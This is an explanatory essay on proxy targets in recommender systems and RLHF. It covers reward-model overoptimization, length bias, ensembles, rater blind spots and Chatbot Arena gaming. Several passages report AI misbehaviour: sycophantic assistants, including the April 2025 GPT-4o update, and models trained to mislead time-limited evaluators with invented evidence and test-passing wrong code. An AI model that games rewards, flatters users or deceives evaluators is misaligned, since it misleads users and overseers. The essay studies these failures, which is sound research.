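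Data on people's behavior can also correct mistaken beliefs about how algorithms affect them. Milli and colleagues cite studies that found people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which means many viewers were looking for such content. Many commentators had believed that YouTube's recommendations led ordinary viewers to extremist videos.

Engagement data is also plentiful, because a platform records it for every post at no extra cost, while very few people will answer a survey about what they have just seen. Stated preferences can also be inaccurate, because people may describe the viewing habits they wish they had. Netflix's engineers noticed that many customers who said they often watched foreign films and documentaries seldom did.

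### Surveys and other signals

Platforms therefore tend to add other signals to engagement instead of replacing it. YouTube asks a small share of viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and trains a model to predict everyone else's ratings. Goodrow wrote that only videos rated four or five stars count as "valued watchtime". The predicted rating is a learned metric, like COMET in translation, and heavy optimization can exploit its errors in the same way.

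*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), by Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, collects public evidence and industry experience. It reports strong evidence that ranking by engagement makes people more likely to keep using a platform. Adding survey answers and measures of quality can increase retention further, so a better proxy may also benefit the company. But changes in ranking seldom affect overall satisfaction or well-being enough for an ordinary experiment to detect.

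Sometimes a platform does have to give something up. *The New York Times* reported in 2020 that Facebook had asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", trained a model to predict the answers, and ranked the bad posts lower. Users saw less low-quality content, but they also opened Facebook less often. The company adopted a weaker version that did not reduce visits. It had a signal closer to what users said they valued, and it used that signal only up to the point where engagement began to fall. (Chatbot developers who trained on users' ratings ran into a related problem.)

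### The 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. She began using YouTube at six and Instagram a few years later, and said compulsive use had contributed to her depression and anxiety. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%. The companies argued that her problems had other causes, including abuse at home, and that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

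*Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay) reports that the jury found both companies negligent in the design or operation of their platforms and found that they had failed to warn of the danger. The jury also decided that this negligence was a "substantial factor" in the plaintiff's harm, a lower bar than being its only cause. Two of the twelve jurors consistently disagreed.

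The case depended on features such as infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts at the bottom of the screen, and autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. The jury did not rule on engagement ranking itself. In the United States, Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026), which criticizes the verdict, quotes the judge's instruction that the companies could not be liable for "recommending any third-party content" to the plaintiff.

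The judge, Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court, had allowed the case to go to trial on the same distinction. In her November 2025 ruling, she wrote that a feature that drives someone to keep consuming harmful content can itself be a source of harm. K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll harmed her, and Kuhl left the jury to decide whether the feature or the content was responsible.

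In terms of the model above, infinite scroll and autoplay make it easier to continue on impulse, while ranking determines what the person sees next. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the two cannot be fully separated, because automatically refilling a bowl does more harm if it holds crisps than if it holds salad. Similarly, autoplay might be harmless after a lecture but hard to resist after a video chosen to hold a child's attention. The jury, however, had to judge infinite scroll and autoplay without considering the content they delivered. Calvert also cites the legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, who objects that all media try to keep their audience, and that novels and television series use cliffhangers to do so.

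Both companies said they would appeal, but first they asked for a new trial, which Kuhl refused on 9 June. She found "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff, regardless of the content the plaintiff had seen there (Sunil, 2026, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*). Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The appeal is expected to address whether Section 230 covers recommendation algorithms, a question the jury instructions had kept out of the trial, according to *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, an article on the site The Race to the Bottom.

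The verdict does not bind other juries, but the trial was a test case for thousands of similar claims. By June, California's state courts had more than 3,300 of these claims and a federal court had about 2,400. Jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial, which had two teenagers as plaintiffs, began in late October. The teenagers had already settled with Meta, TikTok and YouTube. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, before the jury reached a verdict.

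## Reward models trained on human preferences

Platforms supplement engagement metrics with predictions of what viewers would say about a video. Developers of language models made the same kind of prediction a main target of training. Researchers call this procedure *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), and the model that makes the predictions a *reward model*.

A reward model is a learned metric, like COMET in translation, but developers build it to be optimized. It can fail because it mispredicts what the raters would choose, or because the raters choose badly. Most experiments have measured only how well it predicts the raters' choices.

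### Comparisons, loss and penalty

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe OpenAI's use of the method to summarize Reddit posts. It has three steps:

1. Raters read a post and two summaries of it, and pick the better summary.
2. The team trains a reward model on these choices. It is a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a summary y of a post x.
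3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the summarizer to raise that number, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point.

In the second step, training minimizes the average of this loss, where y₁ is the summary the rater chose and y₂ is the other one:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the chosen summary scores 2 points higher, the model gives that choice a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to the score of every summary of a post would not change any prediction.

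In the third step, the reward for a summary is:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes summary y for post x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting model. The average of the logarithm over the trained model's outputs is the KL divergence from the starting model, so β is the penalty per nat of divergence.

For example, if a model picks between two replies with equal probability and then learns to pick the first 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. Multiplying each reply's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the best trade-off between reward and penalty. If the first reply scores one point higher than the second, the model should pick it 73% of the time with β = 1 and 99% with β = 0.2.

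The penalty stops the model from producing the same kind of output every time. It also keeps the outputs fairly similar to those the reward model trained on, where its scores are more likely to be right.

### OpenAI's summaries of Reddit posts

The team used about 123,000 posts that included a short summary by the poster. In an earlier OpenAI project, the raters had liked summaries that the researchers did not, so the team trained the raters closely and checked their work. The raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. The published dataset contains about 65,000 comparisons.

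Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the Reddit authors' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the authors' summaries, the rate was 43%. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback, it was about 70%. This model's summaries tended to be longer, and longer summaries can look better because they cover more. After correcting for length, Stiennon and colleagues estimated the rate at about 65%.

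The feedback-trained models also did well on CNN and Daily Mail articles, although they had trained only on Reddit. The larger one scored almost as well as a model of the same size trained on the news sites' own highlights, and its summaries were about half as long.

Unlike ROUGE, the reward models were sensitive to who did what. When the team reversed people's roles in the Reddit authors' summaries, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. When raters made small edits to improve summaries, the same model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time.

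ROUGE became less useful as the summaries got better. It agreed with raters on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the imitation-trained models. For summaries from the feedback-trained model, its agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward models still agreed with raters 62% of the time.

Raters spent thousands of hours on the training set for Stiennon and colleagues. The team lacked the resources to test whether the same effort spent on writing good example summaries would have helped as much, so they did not show that comparisons are the best use of raters' time.

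### Past the peak

The team also used best-of-n to compare ROUGE and the reward models as targets. Selecting summaries by ROUGE stopped improving quality after fewer candidates, and at a much lower level, than selecting by any of the reward models.

Optimizing against a reward model also improved results only up to a point. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarizers against an early reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked raters to compare the results with the Reddit authors' summaries. The summaries improved with light training, but with more, raters liked them less while the predicted preference kept rising. Eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the raters' choices. Salesforce's summarizer trained on ROUGE also showed this overoptimization, but with the reward model it began later and after a much larger improvement.

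### A "gold" model in place of people

Measuring such a curve precisely takes many human ratings. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model in place of human raters. They treated the scores from this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, as the truth, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses to varied instructions. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these labels, then optimized against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

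They wrote their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score followed a different formula for each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Both a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a is how fast quality rises at first, and b is how quickly errors offset that rise. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then successfully used it to predict results for up to 60,000.

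If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain under best-of-n is d − 0.2d², which peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2.5. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 candidates.

| Candidates (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gain in true score | Gain if b were 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 1.90 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 3.16 |
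| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 | 3.58 |
| 200 billion | 25.02 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |

Ten candidates give 72% of the greatest possible gain, and a hundred give 94%. A developer who went too far and drew a million candidates instead of 1,400 would still keep more than four-fifths of the gain, but would use much more computing time.

Reinforcement learning is easier to overdo. Its formula peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that value. Without a penalty, the KL divergence in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the formula holds that far, a run about 2.7 times as long as the best one would lose everything it had gained.

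Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their scores remained useful for longer. More comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. The size of the model being trained mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

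### What the gold model leaves open

The gold model and the proxies were all GPT-3 models, so they may share errors. If both overrate confident answers, for example, training on the proxy also raises the gold score, which registers as an improvement. People may therefore notice a decline sooner than the curves suggest. Gao and colleagues mention correlated errors as one reason their results might not transfer to real raters.

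The gold model was also perfectly consistent, while human raters usually agree with one another on only 60% to 75% of comparisons, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). An experiment that defines the gold score as the truth also cannot detect errors in human judgement.

The rise and fall are probably real, because Stiennon and colleagues had found the same shape with human raters. The values of a and b are less certain, and I would not use them to decide how long to train a different model on real people's choices.

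### Longer answers

The best-documented error of reward models is overrating length. When the raters in OpenAI's study improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the shorter version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the benefit of RLHF came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences. WebGPT has people's choices between answers to general questions, Stack has technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has conversations with machine-generated preferences. They grouped outputs into bands of similar length and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward occurred within bands, and the rest came from the increase in average answer length from 100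 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words).

They also replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length, which was highest at a target length and fell for shorter or longer responses.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, trained on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
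| Win rate, longest of eight outputs | 48% | 57% | 52% |

*Win rates are against the starting model, as judged by language models standing in for people.*

The length reward did about as well as the learned one. A preference for long answers among the judges can't fully explain this. On WebGPT, training on length produced answers averaging only 118 tokens, about half as long as those from the learned reward. Picking the longest of eight outputs gave longer answers than training on length did, but they did worse. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty plays a role by discouraging padding and repetition, which pushes the model towards more descriptive answers.

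In the WebGPT data, raters preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, which is too weak a preference to explain such a strong bias. But length is easy for a model to learn, and among answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Training then made the answers much longer than those for which the raters' weak preference held. Gao and colleagues use answer length as their example of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

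These models were small by current standards, and no humans judged the outputs. Still, a 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues lists verbosity among the surface features that models most often exploit.

### Stronger penalties and balanced data

A larger KL penalty is the simplest remedy. Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty coefficient β, which cut the WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120. But the resulting model won only 45% of comparisons against the model with standard training, hardly more than the 42% won by the model before any reinforcement learning. The larger penalty had removed most of the improvement from reinforcement learning along with the length.

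Gao and colleagues found that, at any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings, but it makes sense because a penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

Changing the comparisons can do more, though not reliably. Singhal and colleagues removed some of them until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, this produced answers of 148 tokens instead of 257, and the judges preferred them 57% of the time. On WebGPT, it reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, almost to chance. On RLCD, the bias towards length hardly changed, and no remedy they tried worked on all three datasets.

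### Ensembles of reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data, changing only the random seed, and compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

Suppose that four of five reward models score a bad answer at about 2 and the fifth mistakenly scores it at 5, for an average of about 2.6. All five score a better answer at 2.2. Choosing the answer with the highest average would select the bad one, whereas comparing each answer's lowest score would select the better one.

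With a gold model again serving as the ground truth, all three methods improved best-of-n by up to about 30% over a single reward model. When the team flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters, the improvement was up to about 75%. Both figures are for 12,500 candidates, where performance with a single reward model had probably already peaked, so a developer who sampled fewer candidates would gain less from an ensemble.

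For reinforcement learning, the two more cautious methods reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) eliminated the rest without noticeably hurting performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be twenty times larger, and performance suffered. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one model with three output layers did about as well as three separate models while using less compute.

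Results on real human comparisons are less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task that differed only in random seed. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary comparisons but diverged on the outputs of optimized models, much as the fifty ImageNet networks had diverged on damaged images. Given 16 summaries, two reward models built on separately trained language models ranked a different one first more than half the time.

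When a single large reward model chose the best of n summaries, its choices beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% when five reward models built on the same language model chose together, and 90% when the five were built on separately trained language models. The judge was an even larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so these figures may be too high.

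Even the best ensemble of reward models kept the errors its members shared. After reinforcement learning, summaries were twice as long and copied twice as much from the original post. A chat assistant wrote roughly 50% of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the training data.

Averaging reward models reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose half the variance in each model's error is independent and half is shared by all the models. Averaging five models cuts the independent part to a fifth of its size, so the total variance falls from 1 to 0.6, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.5. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as an ensemble grows, training against it approaches the result of training on the members' shared average, including any bias in that average.

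### Fresh comparisons

Asking raters about the trained model's new outputs addresses the cause more directly, because the reward model then learns from the kind of output it will have to score next. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that splitting a training run into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, should add b × d × log k to the final score. By this estimate, each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount.

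*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured overoptimization using a gold model and four rounds of 1,000 instructions each. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence. Most versions of the method improved little after three rounds, and all of them still showed some overoptimization.

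Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but it also gave the last reward model four times as much data as the first. Training on only the newest comparisons kept the amount of data constant and still helped a lot, so their freshness must account for much of the benefit.

Wolf and colleagues also found it safer to restart the language model from its original state in each round. When they instead continued from the previous round's model, a model that had already learned to exploit its reward did not recover, even with a better reward model.

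### How far more comparisons go

More comparisons make a reward model better, but Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

The reasoning resembles the earlier calculation for the best of 1,000 candidates. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of these is about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. The comparisons provide no information about any other response. Both claims assume that the quality of one response is unrelated to the quality of another, but real reward models are useful because they can generalize.

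The rule still fitted their experiments well. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks with consistent labels, and about 95% to 96% with noisy labels. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so the square root in the rule is uncertain. The data clearly exclude growth in proportion to M, or even to its square root.

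More comparisons therefore raise the peak gain only slowly. If it were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. The theory also suggests optimizing harder as comparisons increase, because K should grow in step with log M. Doubling the comparisons then justifies about 0.7 nats more, which for best-of-n means doubling the number of candidates.

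Aouad and colleagues propose testing human preferences next. Their gold model is more than ten times the size of Gao's, but it is still a reward model.

### Agreement with the raters

A good reward model can predict a rater's choice between outputs like those in its training data about as well as another rater can. Although OpenAI's larger reward model was trained only on Reddit posts, it matched raters' choices in 66.5% of comparisons between news summaries, while the raters agreed with one another in 66.9%.

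High agreement on such comparisons does not make a reward model safe to optimize. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, tested this on simulated robots, where the true score is known. Their planner generates 256 possible sequences of movements, scores each with a reward model, and acts on an average weighted toward those with high scores. For a task in which the robot had to open a drawer, one author compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing their true scores. Excluding pairs that seemed too close to call, 97.6% of the choices matched the true ranking.

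With a reward model trained on these labels, the robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs when the planner favoured high-scoring candidates slightly, but in none of 20 when it favoured them strongly. When the true score replaced the reward model, hard search worked better than copying demonstrations, so the search itself was not at fault. Across the tasks, harder search lowered the true score by up to 76%, even though the reward models still predicted 75% to 97% of held-out comparisons correctly.

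Those test comparisons came from the same source as the training data, so they could not show how well the reward model would do on the movements the planner's search would produce. Bakshi and Bose tried several remedies, and labelling the planner's own movements helped most. For a language model, this means asking raters to compare the trained model's outputs, and again after each further round of training.

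## Human approval as a stand-in for quality

Having raters judge a model's newest outputs makes the reward model's scores match the raters' choices more closely, which reduces overoptimization. But even if the reward model predicted those choices perfectly, what raters approve would still sometimes differ from what is true or useful.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. One reply says yes in three confident, well-organized paragraphs. A shorter reply says that ibuprofen can interfere with some of these tablets and that she should ask a pharmacist. If a hurried rater prefers the confident reply, a reward model that scores it higher has correctly predicted the rater's preference.

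### InstructGPT

Human approval was still a far better target than continuing text, which is what OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to do. GPT-3 might respond to a question by writing more questions. In 2022, OpenAI trained it further on example answers and human rankings to produce InstructGPT. Raters preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

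InstructGPT was also more accurate than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarization, 21% of its outputs contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. But people also judged these tests, so the results leave out errors that people tend to miss. ChatGPT, released later that year, used much the same method.

### What raters overlook

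Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, calculated how much different kinds of error lowered people's ratings of a text. One group of crowd workers rated 900 texts, mostly written by language models, from 1 to 5 overall. A second group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered them much less.

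Raters may care little about such errors or may not notice them. To test whether they notice, the researchers secretly instructed models to answer either assertively or cautiously, then themselves checked a sample of the answers. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer.

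Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may sound more confident, so this figure alone does not prove a bias. But if raters overlook errors in confident answers, training on their choices will reward confidence. As preliminary evidence of this, the researchers found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality.

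### Sycophancy

An assistant can also win approval through *sycophancy*, putting agreement with the user ahead of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user answered "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user claimed to have written it.

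"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzed 15,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's training data to see whether human preferences encourage models to tell users what they want to hear. GPT-4 described each pair of replies in terms of 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, and a regression estimated how much each feature influenced the raters. The features predicted 71.3% of choices in new comparisons, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, though raters also rewarded truthfulness.

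Training can magnify even a six-point preference for agreement. Suppose that two replies differ only in whether they agree with the user, and that raters choose the agreeable one 56% of the time. A perfect reward model would score it 0.24 higher, since σ(0.24) = 0.56. The policy that best balances this reward against a KL penalty would give the agreeable reply 92% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99% at β = 0.05. The real effect should be smaller when the user is wrong, because raters also prefer true replies.

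Sharma and colleagues tested this conflict with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they compared a reply that corrected the user and explained why with a reply that agreed persuasively. They picked each persuasive reply from 4,096 attempts, so these were unusually convincing. The reward model for Claude 2 usually scored the explained correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false reply higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the false reply scored higher 95% of the time.

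Crowd workers usually preferred the explained correction too, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so when they chose the false reply, it was probably because they found it convincing rather than flattering. A reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still sometimes reward falsehoods.

Optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Claude 2's reward model was used to choose the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies were less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so preference training cannot be the only cause.

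### Evaluators with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured approval and correctness separately. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a similar model wrote a program to solve a problem. The team trained both models with reinforcement learning and had people judge outputs for 250 problems per task, without knowing whether each output came from before or after training. Evaluators had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgments.

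For the questions, the team tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, the model earned the reward if its program passed the two easiest tests. This rule imitated the evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
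| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

*The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.*

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the first reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator tried. When the team rewarded true correctness, correctness improved and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often.

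A later check by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the question-answering experiment. They report that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the model being trained could seldom work out the right answer. The reward model was not given the passage, so its scores could not reflect whether an answer was right. In a rerun of the original set-up, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time.

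Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Training with a reward model based on general preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The newer model learned little when given the shortened passages, so the missing text explains much of the difference. They repaired only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. The programming experiment also had cut-off problem descriptions in roughly a third of cases.

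People in the original study did accept more wrong answers, but the size of the increase is a poor guide to the effects of ordinary preference training. The study is better evidence about an extreme case in which neither the model nor its reward model can tell which answer is correct, so the model can earn more reward only by becoming more persuasive. Wen, the study's first author, told Chandna and colleagues that the team deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because human judges in an earlier study had not seen the full text either. Raters do often lack the information to check an answer, but developers would normally let the model read the text a question is about.

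### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues acknowledge that approval can reward models for misleading people, and they point out that this has happened in a commercial product trained on its users' feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

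OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret because people may give one for being told they are right. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no figures, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs signal contributed.

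The update looked good in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about its tone and style, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

That A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, because the update had just trained the model on thumbs ratings, and the test measured those same ratings along with users' choices between replies and how much they used the product. Translation researchers had the same problem when they evaluated systems with the metric they had optimized.

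By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. Its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

In its second account, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and might first let volunteers try some updates. It would also let behavioural problems block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. Under that rule, the expert testers' doubts could have stopped the April update.

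### Chatbot Arena's ratings

Chatbot Arena turns user approval into a public ranking, whereas ChatGPT's thumbs ratings are private. A visitor types a prompt and sees replies from two unnamed models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four voting options: the first reply is better, the second is better, they tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations cannot influence it.

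The site cannot simply count wins, because some models face stronger opponents than others. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a rating R and chooses the ratings that best explain all the votes:

probability that A beats B = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their contests, and one rated 20 points above should win 53%. Reward models use the same formula, apart from the scale, to convert score differences into probabilities, but they score single replies instead of whole chatbots.

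*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, analysed more than 240,000 votes and found that they agreed well with expert raters. Visitors ask about whatever they like, so the votes also cover uses that a fixed test would leave out. The ranking soon became one of the most cited in the field, which gave developers a strong reason to do well on it.

### Style control

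In August 2024, the site's operators considered why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low when many users' experience suggested otherwise. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* reports that correcting for length and formatting changed the ranking. The correction adds the differences in length and formatting between the two replies to the formula above. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates how much each difference matters, and a model's rating then reflects only what length and formatting cannot explain.

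Such a correction accounts only for features that someone thought to count. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* because newer models had become noticeably more expressive. The correction can also remove too much, since extra detail and clear headings make some answers more useful. It cannot recover information that the votes never contained, such as whether a confident claim was false.

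### Llama 4 and private testing

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised the Arena rating of an "experimental chat version", which had come second. The model people could download was a different one, and it later ranked 32nd. Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data, claims that Meta had tuned the experimental version for the leaderboard. In an example Surge AI gives, the model responds to "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis but doesn't give the time. Surge AI also checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It has a commercial interest in distrusting free votes, and some of those disagreements may be matters of taste.

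*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private models that Meta was testing on the site in the weeks before the release. The Arena published scores only for models that became public, so a company could test many versions and release the one with the highest score, which is best-of-n selection applied to whole models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

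Two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, although the paper elsewhere gives about 50 points for twenty versions.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena says that any developer may test several versions, under a policy that has been public since March 2024. It objects that the size of the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ, and that the difference between the two identical copies' ratings was within the normal margin of error. It estimates that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes would inflate the best score by about 11 points, and says that new votes then remove this inflation.

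A rough calculation supports a figure closer to the operators'. The identical copies' ratings had margins of about ±20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. The luckiest of 27 identical models would score about two standard errors too high, or 20 points, by the earlier best-of-n formula. An extra 20 points is enough to pass several competitors, but it would add only about three percentage points to a win rate, and fresh votes would gradually correct the error.

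More votes do not erase real differences in how much voters like each version. LMArena argues that any lasting gain must come from a substantially better model, and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. This is right if votes measure quality, but if voters also reward emojis and confident errors, testing 27 versions helps a developer find the one that best wins votes that way, and more votes will only confirm its lead. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the Arena's first reply ignored this incentive to choose versions by their score.

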